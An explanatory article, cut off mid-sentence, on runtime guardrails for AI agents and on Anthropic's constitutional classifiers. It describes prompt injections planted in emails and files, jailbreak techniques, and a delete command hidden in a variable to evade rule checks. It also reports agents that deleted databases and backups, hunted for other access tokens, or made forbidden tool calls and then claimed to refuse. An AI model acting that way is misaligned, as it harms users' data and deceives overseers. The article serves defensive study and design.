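# Runtime safety guardrails for LLM agents

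## What runtime guardrails are and what they are meant to stop

A runtime guardrail is a check that runs while an AI agent is working and can stop, change or escalate what the agent reads, says or does. An agent here is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading their results until a task is done. The tools may include a command line, a web browser, a company database or a payment service, so an agent's errors affect real files and accounts, and some can't be undone. Developers mainly build guardrails by training a filter on labelled examples or by having a second model judge each action against written rules.

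### The agent loop

Suppose a programmer types "clean up old branches" to a coding agent. In the version-control system Git, a branch is a separate line of work on the same code. Some branches exist only on the programmer's machine, and others are on a server the whole team shares.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a user's request, and other agents work in much the same way. The software around the model puts the request into a prompt with standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, which is a single action such as a shell command. If the model requests a call, the software runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can repeat for hundreds of calls before the model returns a final message. The full sequence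 of messages, calls and results is called the trajectory.

The branch request comes from Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which adapts it from the company's log of incidents with its own coding agent. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local copies.

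Because the model only requests a call and other software executes it, a check can hold the delete command and decide whether it runs. A check could also examine the user's request, the list of branches before it enters the prompt, or the agent's closing message. Those three checks would probably have found nothing in this case, because the request is ordinary, a list of branch names is harmless, and the closing message would report a tidy repository. To detect the danger, a check has to compare the delete command with what the user asked for.

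Many such checks use a guard model, which is a model that judges another model's inputs, outputs or actions. Others are fixed rules. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes rules that allow common harmless commands and either block specific dangerous ones or hold them for approval. Such rules take little compute and are predictable, but those that match text are easy to evade. For example, *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a command that stores the name of the delete program in a variable and then calls the variable. Most coding agents also run in a sandbox, which limits where code can write and what it can connect to. Sandboxes don't check the purpose of an action, so, as Yang points out, an agent can send out a customer database through a permitted connection without leaving its sandbox.

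In training-time safety, developers adjust the agent's weights so that it declines harmful requests and respects limits unprompted. A guardrail leaves the weights alone, so its owner can test, tighten or replace it without retraining the agent. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that separate review also changes the incentives. OpenAI optimises the main agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval step as an obstacle, whereas a separate reviewer only has to decide whether to approve. A guardrail does not make the agent itself behave better. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) ran six models with and without enforced rules on their tool calls. Enforcement reduced leaks of personal data in all six, but the models attempted forbidden calls just as often.

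### Why an agent does something dangerous

Anthropic's post lists four reasons: overeagerness, honest mistakes, prompt injection and a misaligned model.

An overeager agent understands the goal and is trying to help, but takes a step that the user did not authorise. To measure this, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, count an action as overeager if the prompt neither explicitly nor implicitly authorises it and it either changes something in the environment or reads a location that the researchers marked as sensitive beforehand. In one scenario, the user asks for a casual tidy-up of a folder that holds rubbish, project files and an old backup with the only copy of a system's live passwords. Three of the four coding agents they ran deleted the backup. They also cite two incidents outside the laboratory: an agent from the company Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records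 in 2025, and an agent in the code editor Cursor erased the production database of a firm called PocketOS, along with its backup, in 2026.

It is hard to say how often agents exceed what the user authorised. When Qu and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, prompts that spelled out what the user had authorised, it overstepped in 0.0% of runs. When they removed only that passage, the rate rose to 17.1%. A follow-up, *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of 10,000 runs on harmless tasks, but its method steers runs towards the scenarios that most often provoke the behaviour, so the figure does not estimate the rate in ordinary use. Product rankings also differ between the two studies. OpenHands, an agent framework that tends to ask before continuing, had the lowest rates in the first study but, when paired with one particular model, the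 highest in the second, at 57.2%.

Honest mistakes happen when the agent misjudges what an action will affect, such as when it mistakes a shared resource for a test copy or somebody else's branch for its own. In another example from Anthropic's log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the computing cluster and tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague. An observer may be unable to tell this kind of mistake from overeagerness, and the branch deletion could be either.

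In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page, file or tool result. When the agent reads them, they redirect it from the user's task to the attacker's. For example, a file might contain an instruction to send the project's passwords to some address "for validation".

A misaligned model pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not currently see this in practice, but that statement does not cover later models. Trębacz and colleagues warn against relying on their own reviewer to catch a misaligned model, because a model that hides its intent can make a request look harmless or act inside the sandbox, which the reviewer does not monitor.

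Anthropic says the defence is the same in all four cases, which is to block the action. The response is the same, but detection depends on which signs a check looks for. *ToolSafe* (2026) describes a guard model that checks for two signs of an unsafe tool call, a harmful request from the user and a link between the proposed action and a third party's attack, neither of which is present in the branch deletion.

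The list takes the user's wishes as the standard, so it omits a fifth case, in which the user wants to cause harm. Someone who talks an agent into exporting patient records has authorised every step. AgentHarm, a benchmark Yang describes, covers this case with more than 110 harmful tasks in 11 categories and measures how readily an agent complies. Such users often rely on a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets a model to provide what its safeguards should withhold. Checking only whether the user authorised an action does not stop them, so a guardrail also needs some rules that apply whatever the user says. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a few such rules, including a ban on sending code or secrets to outside parties. Users can still switch the mode off or run the command by hand, so the ban restrains the agent much more than it restrains a determined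 user.

### How to count a guardrail's errors

A guardrail can fail by flagging something harmless or by letting something dangerous through. The example below uses invented counts for 1,000 tool calls to define the usual measures.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous calls | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless calls | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| All calls | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless calls that the guardrail flags, here 19 of 950, or 2%. The miss rate, which Anthropic calls the false-negative rate, is the share of dangerous calls that it lets through, here 10 of 50, or 20%. Recall is one minus the miss rate, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged calls that are dangerous, here 40 of 59, or 68%.

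F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With these counts it comes to 0.73. Some researchers report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the dangerous and harmless classes. Here macro-F1 is 0.86, which is higher because the harmless calls are easy to classify.

Precision and F1 depend on how common dangerous calls are, so scores from a test set can be misleading about real use. If the same guardrail, with its 2% false positive rate and 80% recall, checks 100,000 calls of which 50 are dangerous, it raises 1,999 false alarms alongside its 40 correct flags, and precision falls from 68% to about 2%.

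Attack success rate measures the agent and guardrail together. Suppose an attacker made 200 prompt injection attempts, of which the agent ignored 150 and the other 50 led to the 50 dangerous calls. If the 10 calls that got past the guardrail all achieved the attacker's aim, the attack success rate is 10 of 200, or 5%, even though the guardrail missed 20% of the dangerous calls.

The distinction matters when reading published results. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the company's guardrail switched on. Without it, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%, so the agents themselves accounted for nearly all of the resistance. In the same test, the success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 19.03% without OpenAI's reviewer and 5.83% with it. The measured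 difference was far larger for OpenAI's reviewer because more attacks got past the agent.

### From filtering text to checking actions

Guardrails began as content moderation for chatbots, with classifiers that sorted text into fixed categories of harm. Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, and NeMo Guardrails, Nvidia's toolkit for controlling a chatbot's dialogue, both date from 2023. In January 2025 Anthropic published Constitutional Classifiers, filters trained on data that a model generated from a constitution, which is a set of plain-language rules about what to allow and what to refuse. Checks on individual agent actions reached widely used products in 2026. Claude Code's auto mode arrived in March, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and Codex's Auto-review followed in April. In August Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its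 individual and team plans.

Content filters were not enough for agents because, as *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes them, they treat safety as a property of the text alone, and a command's wording may not show what it does. Yang argues that Llama Guard's verdict on a command to erase an entire disk will depend on the surrounding text, when what matters is that the command is irreversible. The text can also contradict the agent's actions. Cartagena and Teixeira found that all six of their models sometimes refused a request in their final message after making the forbidden tool call in the same run. This still happened in 219 runs when a system prompt told the models to verify authorisation before every call. A filter on the agent's messages would have passed these runs because the final message was a refusal.

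It is even harder to tell from the wording whether an action was authorised. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety From Within*, describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile an invoice. The agent pays the right vendor the right amount. No message in the trajectory reads as harmful, and the payment is unsafe only because the user asked for a review and not a payment.

To test whether existing guard models could detect unsafe tool use of this general kind, Jiao and Anderson built pairs of trajectories whose messages and final action were byte-identical. The trajectories in each pair differed only in the description of the tool being called, which lacked some information in the unsafe one. All three open guard models gave the unsafe trajectory the higher risk score no more often than chance. On other pairs, where one trajectory contained openly harmful content, the same models ranked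 the unsafe one higher more than 70% of the time. An incomplete tool description is a narrow example of unsafe tool use and differs considerably from the unauthorised payment. Jiao and Anderson are also proposing a rival detector, which uses a model's internal states instead of its verdict. Still, because the messages and action were the same within each pair, the result isolates what a judgement based on wording alone would miss.

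Training a guard model on agent trajectories helps, though less than one might hope. Across six sets of labelled trajectories, Jiao and Anderson measured an average macro-F1 of 38.4 out of 100 for Qwen3Guard, a content moderation model, and 62.3 for AgentDoG, which its developers trained to assess agent trajectories. Their own detector reached 86.2 when its training data included other examples from the same six sets. Most of its lead came from this familiarity with the sets, since the detector's score fell to 65.7 when they held each set out of training, against 61.1 for AgentDoG in the same comparison.

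## Deciding where the checks sit and what each one sees

Even guard models trained on agent trajectories misjudge many of them, so developers should settle as much as they can before relying on a model's judgment. They can then place checks at several points in a task, from the user's request to the final reply. These checks differ in what information they have access to and how much delay they add.

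In an invented example, an online shop's software starts an agent with the instruction "Handle the refund request in this email" and sends the agent's final message to the customer. The agent can open the email, look up orders and issue refunds. The customer wants $40 back for a broken kettle. Below the signature, the email also contains a message to the agent in white text on a white background. It says that a manager has approved a refund for the customer's $90 headphones and that both refunds should go to a certain gift card.

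### What to settle before a model judges

A sandbox limits how far any mistake can reach. In OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the guide to Codex's reviewer, only actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary need review, such as editing files outside the permitted folders or requesting a blocked website. Everything else runs without delay. If too many routine actions reach the reviewer, OpenAI advises users to adjust the boundary instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them. These adjustments should be narrow. Letting the agent run a project's tests is fairly safe, but letting it run any Python command allows almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send out data. Anthropic's auto mode drops such broad permissions when the user switches it on. Sandboxes also need upkeep because someone has to configure each new capability.

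Narrow credentials limit the damage in a similar way. In one incident from Anthropic's log, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens, which might have belonged to a different task. It would have found no others if the machine had held only the token for its own task. The shop could give its agent a payment key that can only issue refunds against existing orders.

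Many of the remaining requirements are precise enough for ordinary code to enforce. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) calls such checks symbolic guardrails. Most compare a tool call with a database before the call runs, for example to confirm that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. Others enforce the format of a call, block all tools until the customer has logged in, or keep certain data away from the agent. Still others use a program instead of the model to ask the user for confirmation, or replace the agent's reply with a template.

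To find out how much such rules could cover, Hong and colleagues reviewed the policies of three benchmarks. Their agents handle airline bookings (τ²-Bench), act as a voice assistant in a car (CAR-bench) and work with medical records (MedAgentBench). MedAgentBench had no safety policy, so the researchers used language models to generate one. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74%), and all but five of those needed only simple checks. The researchers then ran agents that had the full policy in their prompt, with and without the coded rules.

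| Benchmark and model | Requirements code could enforce | Runs that broke a coded rule, without guardrails | Task success without guardrails | Task success with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, GPT-4o | 42 of 51 | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-Bench, GPT-5 | 42 of 51 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 17 of 18 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 34 of 57 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

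With the guardrails on, no run broke a coded rule, because the code refuses any call that would break one. Task success did not fall. It rose by a statistically significant amount on CAR-bench and MedAgentBench, but not on τ²-Bench, which had only 50 tasks. The MedAgentBench gain depends on the comparison, since agents using the benchmark's original, more general tools already succeeded on 64% of tasks. Hong and colleagues suggest that agents did better because a blocked call returns an error naming the broken requirement, so the agent can try something else instead of finishing with a wrong result.

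Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, found a small cost instead. Their system, LeanGuard, checks every proposed call against a policy written in Lean 4, a programming language that can also verify mathematical proofs. The decision has this form:

allow = (at least one permit applies) and (every requirement holds) and (no prohibition applies) and (no check returns an error)

LeanGuard treats missing data as an error, so it blocks the call when it lacks the facts to decide. A requirement can also refer to earlier steps. For example, the agent may have to look up an order before changing it. Sankar and colleagues proved that the program carries out the policy as written, but the proof can't establish that the policy is right or complete. They drafted their policy with a language model and then corrected it by hand.

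Sankar and colleagues ran five Qwen models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 τ²-Bench tasks in retail, airline and telecom service. Without LeanGuard, the agents carried out at least 33 calls that the policy forbids, in 28 of 1,390 runs. With LeanGuard, they carried out none. The rate of forbidden calls without LeanGuard is far lower than in Hong and colleagues' study, partly because Sankar and colleagues counted only calls that changed data and could not check afterwards whether the customer had consented. Task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when a blocked call returned only a refusal. When LeanGuard also returned the broken rule and a hint, success was 70.9%, not significantly different from success without LeanGuard. Success fell most on retail tasks, from 73.9% to 66.0% even with the hints.

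A stricter policy interferes much more with legitimate tasks. On DTap, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks, Sankar and colleagues let agents read records but change nothing. The success rate fell from 57.9% to 5.9% for attacks in the user's own message, and from 22.3% to 3.8% for attacks hidden in other material. Success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, mainly because the policy blocked changes that the tasks needed. In telecom, where few tasks needed changes, legitimate task success stayed at about 75%. Read-only access therefore suits agents that mostly look things up, but not agents that must make changes, such as issuing refunds.

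Fixed rules can't capture some requirements. Hong and colleagues list four kinds: keeping a certain tone, not making unsupported claims, following a set procedure in conversation, and applying common sense. For example, a policy may say that the agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks, but code can't decide what counts as asking. A developer could block the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation", which is enforceable but crude. Agents with open-ended tasks are a bigger problem. Nobody can list every harmful command a coding agent might write, whereas a shop can list what its refund agent may do. Among 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents, Hong and colleagues found none that stated checkable rules for the agent's tasks as a whole.

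AgentTrust, Yang's system, applies rules to this open-ended case by trying to judge a command by its effect. It first rewrites the command into plainer forms, for instance by filling in variables and decoding disguised characters, without running any part of it. This exposes tricks such as the delete command hidden in a variable. AgentTrust then checks every version against 170 rules and keeps the most severe verdict, which can be allow, warn, block or review. If a component fails, the verdict is review. An optional language model judges cases that the rules leave open, such as an upload whose danger depends on the file's contents.

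On 300 test actions, the rules alone gave the right verdict 95.0% of the time, with a false positive rate of 2.3% and a miss rate of 5.4%, in about 2 milliseconds per action. The language model DeepSeek-V3, judging the same actions without the rules, was right 82.3% of the time and took about 1.3 seconds. It raised more false alarms (7.5%) but missed fewer dangerous actions (2.3%). When Yang used both and kept the harsher verdict, the miss rate fell to 0.8% and the false positive rate rose to 9.0%.

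The command rewriting clearly helps. On another 630 actions, about 95 of them disguised, the miss rate rose from 6.4% to 15.7% when Yang turned it off. The overall scores are probably too high, though, because Yang wrote the rules and labelled the 300 actions alone, then added rules after seeing which of the 630 the system got wrong. The paper also gives two different accuracy figures for the 630 actions, 96.7% and 95.4%. AgentTrust works out a command's effects from its text, so it can't follow what data a program will handle once it runs.

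### The checkpoints in order

A check on the user's message can catch jailbreaks and openly harmful requests before the agent starts. LlamaFirewall, one of the toolkits that *guardscope* (2026) surveys, includes a jailbreak detector that does this. The check runs once per message, so it adds little overhead to a long task, but it has no information about what the agent will later read or do. In the shop, the only user message is the shop's own harmless instruction. If customers typed to the agent directly, the planted text could arrive in their messages instead. *MAS-Guard* (2026) covers both routes with separate checks for injections in user messages and in tool results. It can also intercept a new tool when the developer registers it, before the agent relies on the tool's description.

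The email reaches the agent as a tool result. Before the agent reads it, a check can look for text that tries to redirect the agent. When Anthropic's auto mode finds something suspicious, it adds a warning and passes the result on. That suits the shop, because the email also contains the genuine request. A tool called Presidio can remove sensitive data at this point too. Every file, page and message needs a check, so the delay grows with the amount the agent reads. Checking incoming text doesn't show whether the agent will obey it, and it doesn't help against an overeager agent that has read nothing suspicious.

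Suppose the check misses the white text and the agent proposes two refunds to the gift card. A check on the tool call is the last chance to stop the refunds. It blocks both calls because the shop has a fixed rule that refunds go back to the original payment method. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a design in which the agent then receives corrective feedback and may try again, and the system alerts a person if the agent keeps failing. The agent now proposes the same two refunds to the customer's own card. Both satisfy every rule, because the customer did buy the headphones and the amount matches the order. As with the branch deletion, only a comparison with the customer's request can reveal the problem with the second refund. MAS-Guard uses a language model to make this kind of comparison for sensitive actions that change something.

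Delay matters most at this checkpoint because the agent has to wait for each verdict. Fixed rules add almost no delay. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) measured averages of roughly 0.1 to 0.25 milliseconds per call for simple checks. A model that takes a second per check would add more than three minutes to a task with 200 calls. Guards that are themselves agents, drawing up a checklist and reasoning through it, are slower still. *ToolSafe* found that one of these, AGrail, took about eight times as long per check as a single guard model. Anthropic reduces the delay by letting file reads and edits inside the project folder skip its classifier, since reads change nothing and version control makes the edits easy to review.

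Some agents delegate part of a task to a subagent, a second agent with its own session. The shop's agent might tell a payments subagent to "refund the kettle and the headphones, both approved". In the subagent's session, this instruction takes the place of the user's request, so a guard there would treat the headphones refund as authorised. Anthropic therefore adds two checks to each hand-off. The first runs at delegation, when the guard can still compare the instruction with the original request and refuse it. The second runs when the subagent returns its results, in case it read a planted instruction while working. This check covers everything the subagent did, but it only attaches a warning to the results, and by then any payment has already gone through.

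*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) puts its guardrail just before the final reply, because a check after every tool call would slow the agent noticeably. The guardrail checks the reply together with the trajectory that produced it. In the shop, it could flag a reply confirming a refund that the customer never visibly asked for, but the refund would already have been paid. An output check is still worth having because some harm is entirely in the reply, such as a false statement about the shop's refund policy, which requires no tool call. Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on DTap attacks against customer-service and travel agents, including some that the benchmark judges only by the reply. Of those, 30.2% still succeeded with LeanGuard on, compared with 41.0% without it.

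Reviewing the whole trajectory can reveal a danger spread over several harmless-looking steps. AgentTrust checks for seven such sequences during a session, including one in which an agent reads a password file, encodes it and sends it out. The check added about 1.6 milliseconds per action. It didn't change Yang's scores, because his tests cleared the session before every action and so contained no sequences to find. Having a model reread a growing trajectory at every step also takes a lot of computation. Yang's software sends the model only the new part where it can, which cut the estimated volume of text by 87% in a simulation. A review after the session adds no delay, but it comes too late to prevent anything. The shop's reviewer could connect the white text, the blocked gift card and the second refund, then try to recover the $90 and write a new rule.

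### How much to show a guard

A guard needs enough context to understand the task, but hostile text in that context or the agent's own justifications can mislead it. If the shop's guard reads the email, it sees that the customer asked about a kettle, but it also sees the claim that a manager approved the headphones refund. If it reads the agent's messages as well, it may find a confident explanation of why both refunds are in order. Without either, it has only the instruction to handle a refund request, and it can't tell whether even the kettle refund is right.

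Developers have made different choices about what the guard sees. Anthropic hides tool results and the agent's prose from its classifier. OpenAI's reviewer reads tool results and the messages that the agent shows the user, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. *AgentDoG 1.5* includes the reasoning where it is available. Anthropic's classifier did worse on overeager actions when it was also shown the agent's messages and tool results, and it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for when it was shown only tool calls. Those tests involved a coding agent, whose user states the task directly. The refund agent's task arrives inside an email from outside, so a guard that never reads tool results would see neither the request nor the attack.

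One way around this is to give the guard facts from a source the attacker can't write to. LeanGuard takes its facts from the company's database and a log of earlier events, and never treats text in a tool result as evidence. If an action needs the customer's confirmation, the customer gives it on a separate trusted screen, and it is valid only once, for that exact action. The shop could ask customers to select the items they want refunded on its own website. The guard could then compare each refund with the selection, which would include the kettle but not the headphones, without reading the email. A dishonest customer could still select the headphones too, but that would be an ordinary returns dispute, which the shop presumably has a policy for.

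## Training a classifier from a written constitution

Guard models need training examples, but real examples of the most dangerous cases are rare. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic instead wrote a constitution listing what to block and what to allow, had a language model write examples of both, and trained classifiers on them. The constitution serves only to create the classifiers' labeled training data. Developers don't use it to train the chatbot, and the system doesn't check the full list at run time.

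The classifiers are meant to stop people from getting a chatbot's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues worried most about universal jailbreaks, single strategies that get detailed answers to nearly every question in a field. Making such a weapon takes many steps, and a novice can't tell a wrong answer from a right one, so an attacker needs reliable help with most of them. A defence can therefore let an occasional answer through and still be useful.

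### From rules to training data

The published constitution deals with chemical weapons. Its harmful list covers acquiring, producing and weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals, and evading the controls on their sale. The harmless list is much longer and has three groups. The first is ordinary chemistry, such as cooking, batteries and school laboratory work. The second is harmful requests that have nothing to do with chemistry, such as creating a phishing scam, because this classifier only detects chemical weapons content and other safeguards deal with phishing. The third is harmless requests on other subjects. Some of these, such as scaling up agricultural production or purifying natural gas, share vocabulary with the harmful list, presumably so that the classifier can't rely on keywords.

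A helpful-only model then writes queries for each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. This model is trained to follow instructions but has no safety training, so it rarely refuses. Another model filters out the refusals that do occur. Sharma and colleagues describe this filtering as crucial, since refusals and off-topic answers would otherwise enter the training data under the wrong label.

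Software then augments the examples by translating and paraphrasing them, changing the system prompt around them, rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and combining several of these changes. The meaning stays the same, so each example keeps its label, and the classifier trains on many forms of each harmful idea.

For automated red teaming, the researchers gave the helpful-only model descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and asked it to invent new attacks, including long ones spread over several messages. Automated red teaming improved their first classifiers, but they left it out of the later ones because its supposedly benign examples were too close to the harmful categories, which made the labels unreliable. They advise checking that every generated attack gets a harmful answer from an unprotected model.

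The training data also included ordinary harmless queries and answers from contractors, not Anthropic's users. Training started from a language model. For the later classifiers, a model that had only been pretrained worked better than one with safety training, probably because the safety-trained model had already learned a different idea of harm. For instance, it may treat any discussion of explosives as dangerous, while this constitution covers only chemical weapons.

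Sharma and colleagues compared classifiers trained with and without the examples generated from the harmless list, keeping the contractors' pool in both versions. Including the examples improved robustness to attacks by more than 40%. Harmless examples help a classifier catch harmful ones because they allow a lower threshold, the score above which the system blocks. If a classifier gives ordinary chemistry questions high scores, its developer has to raise the threshold to avoid blocking them, and then more attacks fall below it. Leaving out any one of the three harmless groups also made the classifiers worse, especially the output classifier.

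When the classifier wrongly blocks something, developers can add a harmless category to the list that covers it, generate new examples and retrain the classifier. Preliminary experiments suggested that this reduces false positives.

### Stopping an answer midway

The 2025 design has two classifiers. The input classifier reads the user's prompt before the chatbot answers. The output classifier reads only the answer and must check it as it appears, because users expect to see text straight away and checking after display would be too late.

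The output classifier therefore produces a score after every token, the word or word fragment that a language model generates at each step. The score estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, given the part written so far. For an answer of T tokens, training minimises this loss:

L = λ × L_NTP + Σ (k = 1 to T) BCE(y, p_k)

Here y is 1 if the full answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and p_k is the score after the first k tokens. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is −log(p_k) for a harmful answer and −log(1 − p_k) for a harmless one, so it grows as the score moves away from the correct label. L_NTP is the usual next-token prediction loss, weighted by λ. It helps prevent overfitting by maintaining the model's general language ability.

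Training applies a penalty at every token, whereas an ordinary classifier would receive only one, for its verdict on the finished answer. This pushes the classifier to raise its score as soon as the text warrants it. At run time, the system compares each new score with the threshold and ends the answer the first time a score exceeds it.

Because the system can't resume an answer it has stopped, the highest score so far matters more than the latest one. Training directly on that running maximum was unstable, since only the highest-scoring token then affects the model's weights. Sharma and colleagues moved towards it gradually:

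p_k = (1 − ω) × s_k + ω × max(s_1, …, s_k)

In this formula, s_k is the raw score at token k. The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training.

An output classifier could stop an answer only after the answer has given harmful information. To test for this, the researchers took 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts. For each answer the output classifier had flagged, they kept only the text up to the token where the classifier would have stopped it. A language model judged that 117 of these shortened answers, or 1.17% of all attempts, already contained harmful information.

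### The 2025 prototype

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. They invited 405 people, of whom about 183 were active, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the classifiers switched on, to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. From usage logs and self-reports, the researchers estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours trying, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

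A language model graded the answers against a checklist of information that an unguarded model typically gave. An answer passed if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, not counting one apparent success that exploited a software fault. Nine reports passed on more than six. No report answered more than five questions in as much detail as an unguarded model, and the best participant reached six by combining several reports.

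The conditions mostly favoured the attackers. They knew how the system was built, and for most of the programme they learned which answers had passed and could try again. The best reports often exploited the grading. Some attackers reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others elicited answers so long that they happened to match the checklist. However, the bounty paid out for answers with half the detail an unguarded model would give, so participants had little reason to look for anything stronger.

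The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Refusing so much makes attacks easier to stop, so the test showed that this kind of defence could withstand thousands of hours of attacks, but only with a refusal rate too high for any product.

The researchers compared the layers of defence on a random tenth of the programme's prompts. About 16% of attacks succeeded against a model with no safety training and about 14% against one with it. Adding the input classifier reduced the success rate to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The rates without classifiers were low, probably because many participants had reworded the questions to get them past the classifiers.

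Sharma and colleagues also estimated how much partial answers help an attacker. In their model of a 50-step process, a novice completes a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. If the attacker gets full detail on 60% of steps and half on the rest, as a generous reading of the best participant's results suggests, the average chance per step is 77%. The chance of completing all 50 steps then falls from about 8%, with full detail on every step, to about two in a million. The real reduction would be smaller because the model assumes that steps are independent and can't be retried.

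### The later 2025 classifiers

Sharma and colleagues built a second system that was practical enough for a company to run. They trained its classifiers from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, used more data and augmentation, and greatly expanded the harmless list. The new constitution covered only chemical weapons.

The chatbot refused over 95% of automated attacks whose techniques had not appeared in the augmented training data, compared with 14% without the classifiers. An attack counted as successful if the answer covered a quarter of the topics in an unguarded answer, which is easier for the attacker than the half required in the bounty.

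The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post accompanying the paper, describes this increase as not statistically significant. The classifiers also increased compute costs by 23.7%. A larger Claude model prompted to judge the same text, without special training, was less robust and cost more than the classifiers, even with 32 examples in the prompt.

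The fall from 44% to 0.38 points reflects a narrower subject as well as better training. With the prototype's broader constitution, the improved method led to refusals of about 1.74% of traffic. The average over all users also understates the effect on chemists. Among 1,000 harmless chemistry conversations, the classifiers blocked 3.4% on top of the 3.6% that the chatbot refused. The false positive rate was 26.05% on difficult chemistry questions from GPQA, a benchmark of expert-level science, and 1.50% on easier ones from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark. Larger classifiers did better on both, so Sharma and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to limited understanding of chemistry.

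People got further than the automated attacks when Anthropic opened a version focused on chemical weapons to the public for a week in February 2025. According to Anthropic, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, and one of them had a universal jailbreak. Participants had an automatic grader that told them immediately whether an answer was good enough, which a real attacker would not have, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. Still, the result shows that the method does not make universal jailbreaks impossible.

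### Judging the answer together with the question

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that exploited the separation between the input and output classifiers. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters a harmful request through innocent-looking material and has the chatbot reassemble it. In an obfuscation attack, the chatbot disguises its answer so that it looks harmless to anyone who hasn't read the question.

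These attacks make the chatbot less capable, which limits their value to an attacker. On GPQA's hardest set, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally but 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. The difference between the two attacks is worrying because it suggests that attackers could find a disguise that reduces the model's capability even less.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one exchange classifier. It reads the prompt, then evaluates the answer in the context of that prompt, a small batch of tokens at a time. Their existing input classifier already did this well, so they needed no new training method. The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the old pair because a larger model now processed the answers.

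To compare the designs, they counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that answered more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. They found 13 in 695,000 queries against the old design and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The second rate is less than half the first, but at the old rate 226,000 queries would have produced only about four, so the difference could easily be luck. The time attackers needed also suggests that the exchange classifier is harder to break. Four attacks on the old design answered all eight questions with at least half the detail, after an average of 27 hours' work by the participants' own account. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours.

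### Making it cheap enough to run on everything

To reduce compute, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front. It checked every exchange and passed about 10% of them to a larger one, which made the decision. The first classifier could raise many false alarms because a flag only sent the exchange for a second check. This cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier alone. Much of the saving came from a newer model and more efficient software, which alone cut the second classifier's compute to a third.

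Participants in the bounty found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, but no single attack got the model to answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model would. According to a footnote, expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, although they needed automated tools and a great deal of effort. A bounty therefore measures only what its participants can do in the time they are willing to spend, and a more determined group may do better.

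The last step was to replace the small classifier with a linear probe. As a language model processes each token, it computes a large set of internal numbers called activations. A probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds them up and turns the total into a probability:

p_t = σ(w · a_t + b)

Here a_t is the list of activations at token t, w and b are learned, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The chatbot has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. The researchers estimate that it takes about 377,000 operations per token for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, compared with about 8 billion for a separate small classifier.

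Labels for whole conversations make a probe hard to train. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless questions and only one goes on to ask about weapons. The shared opening is labelled harmful in one case and harmless in the other, so the standard loss pushes the probe towards a score of 50% there, although nothing harmful has happened yet. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave each token's error a weight that depends on how harmful the probe currently rates it:

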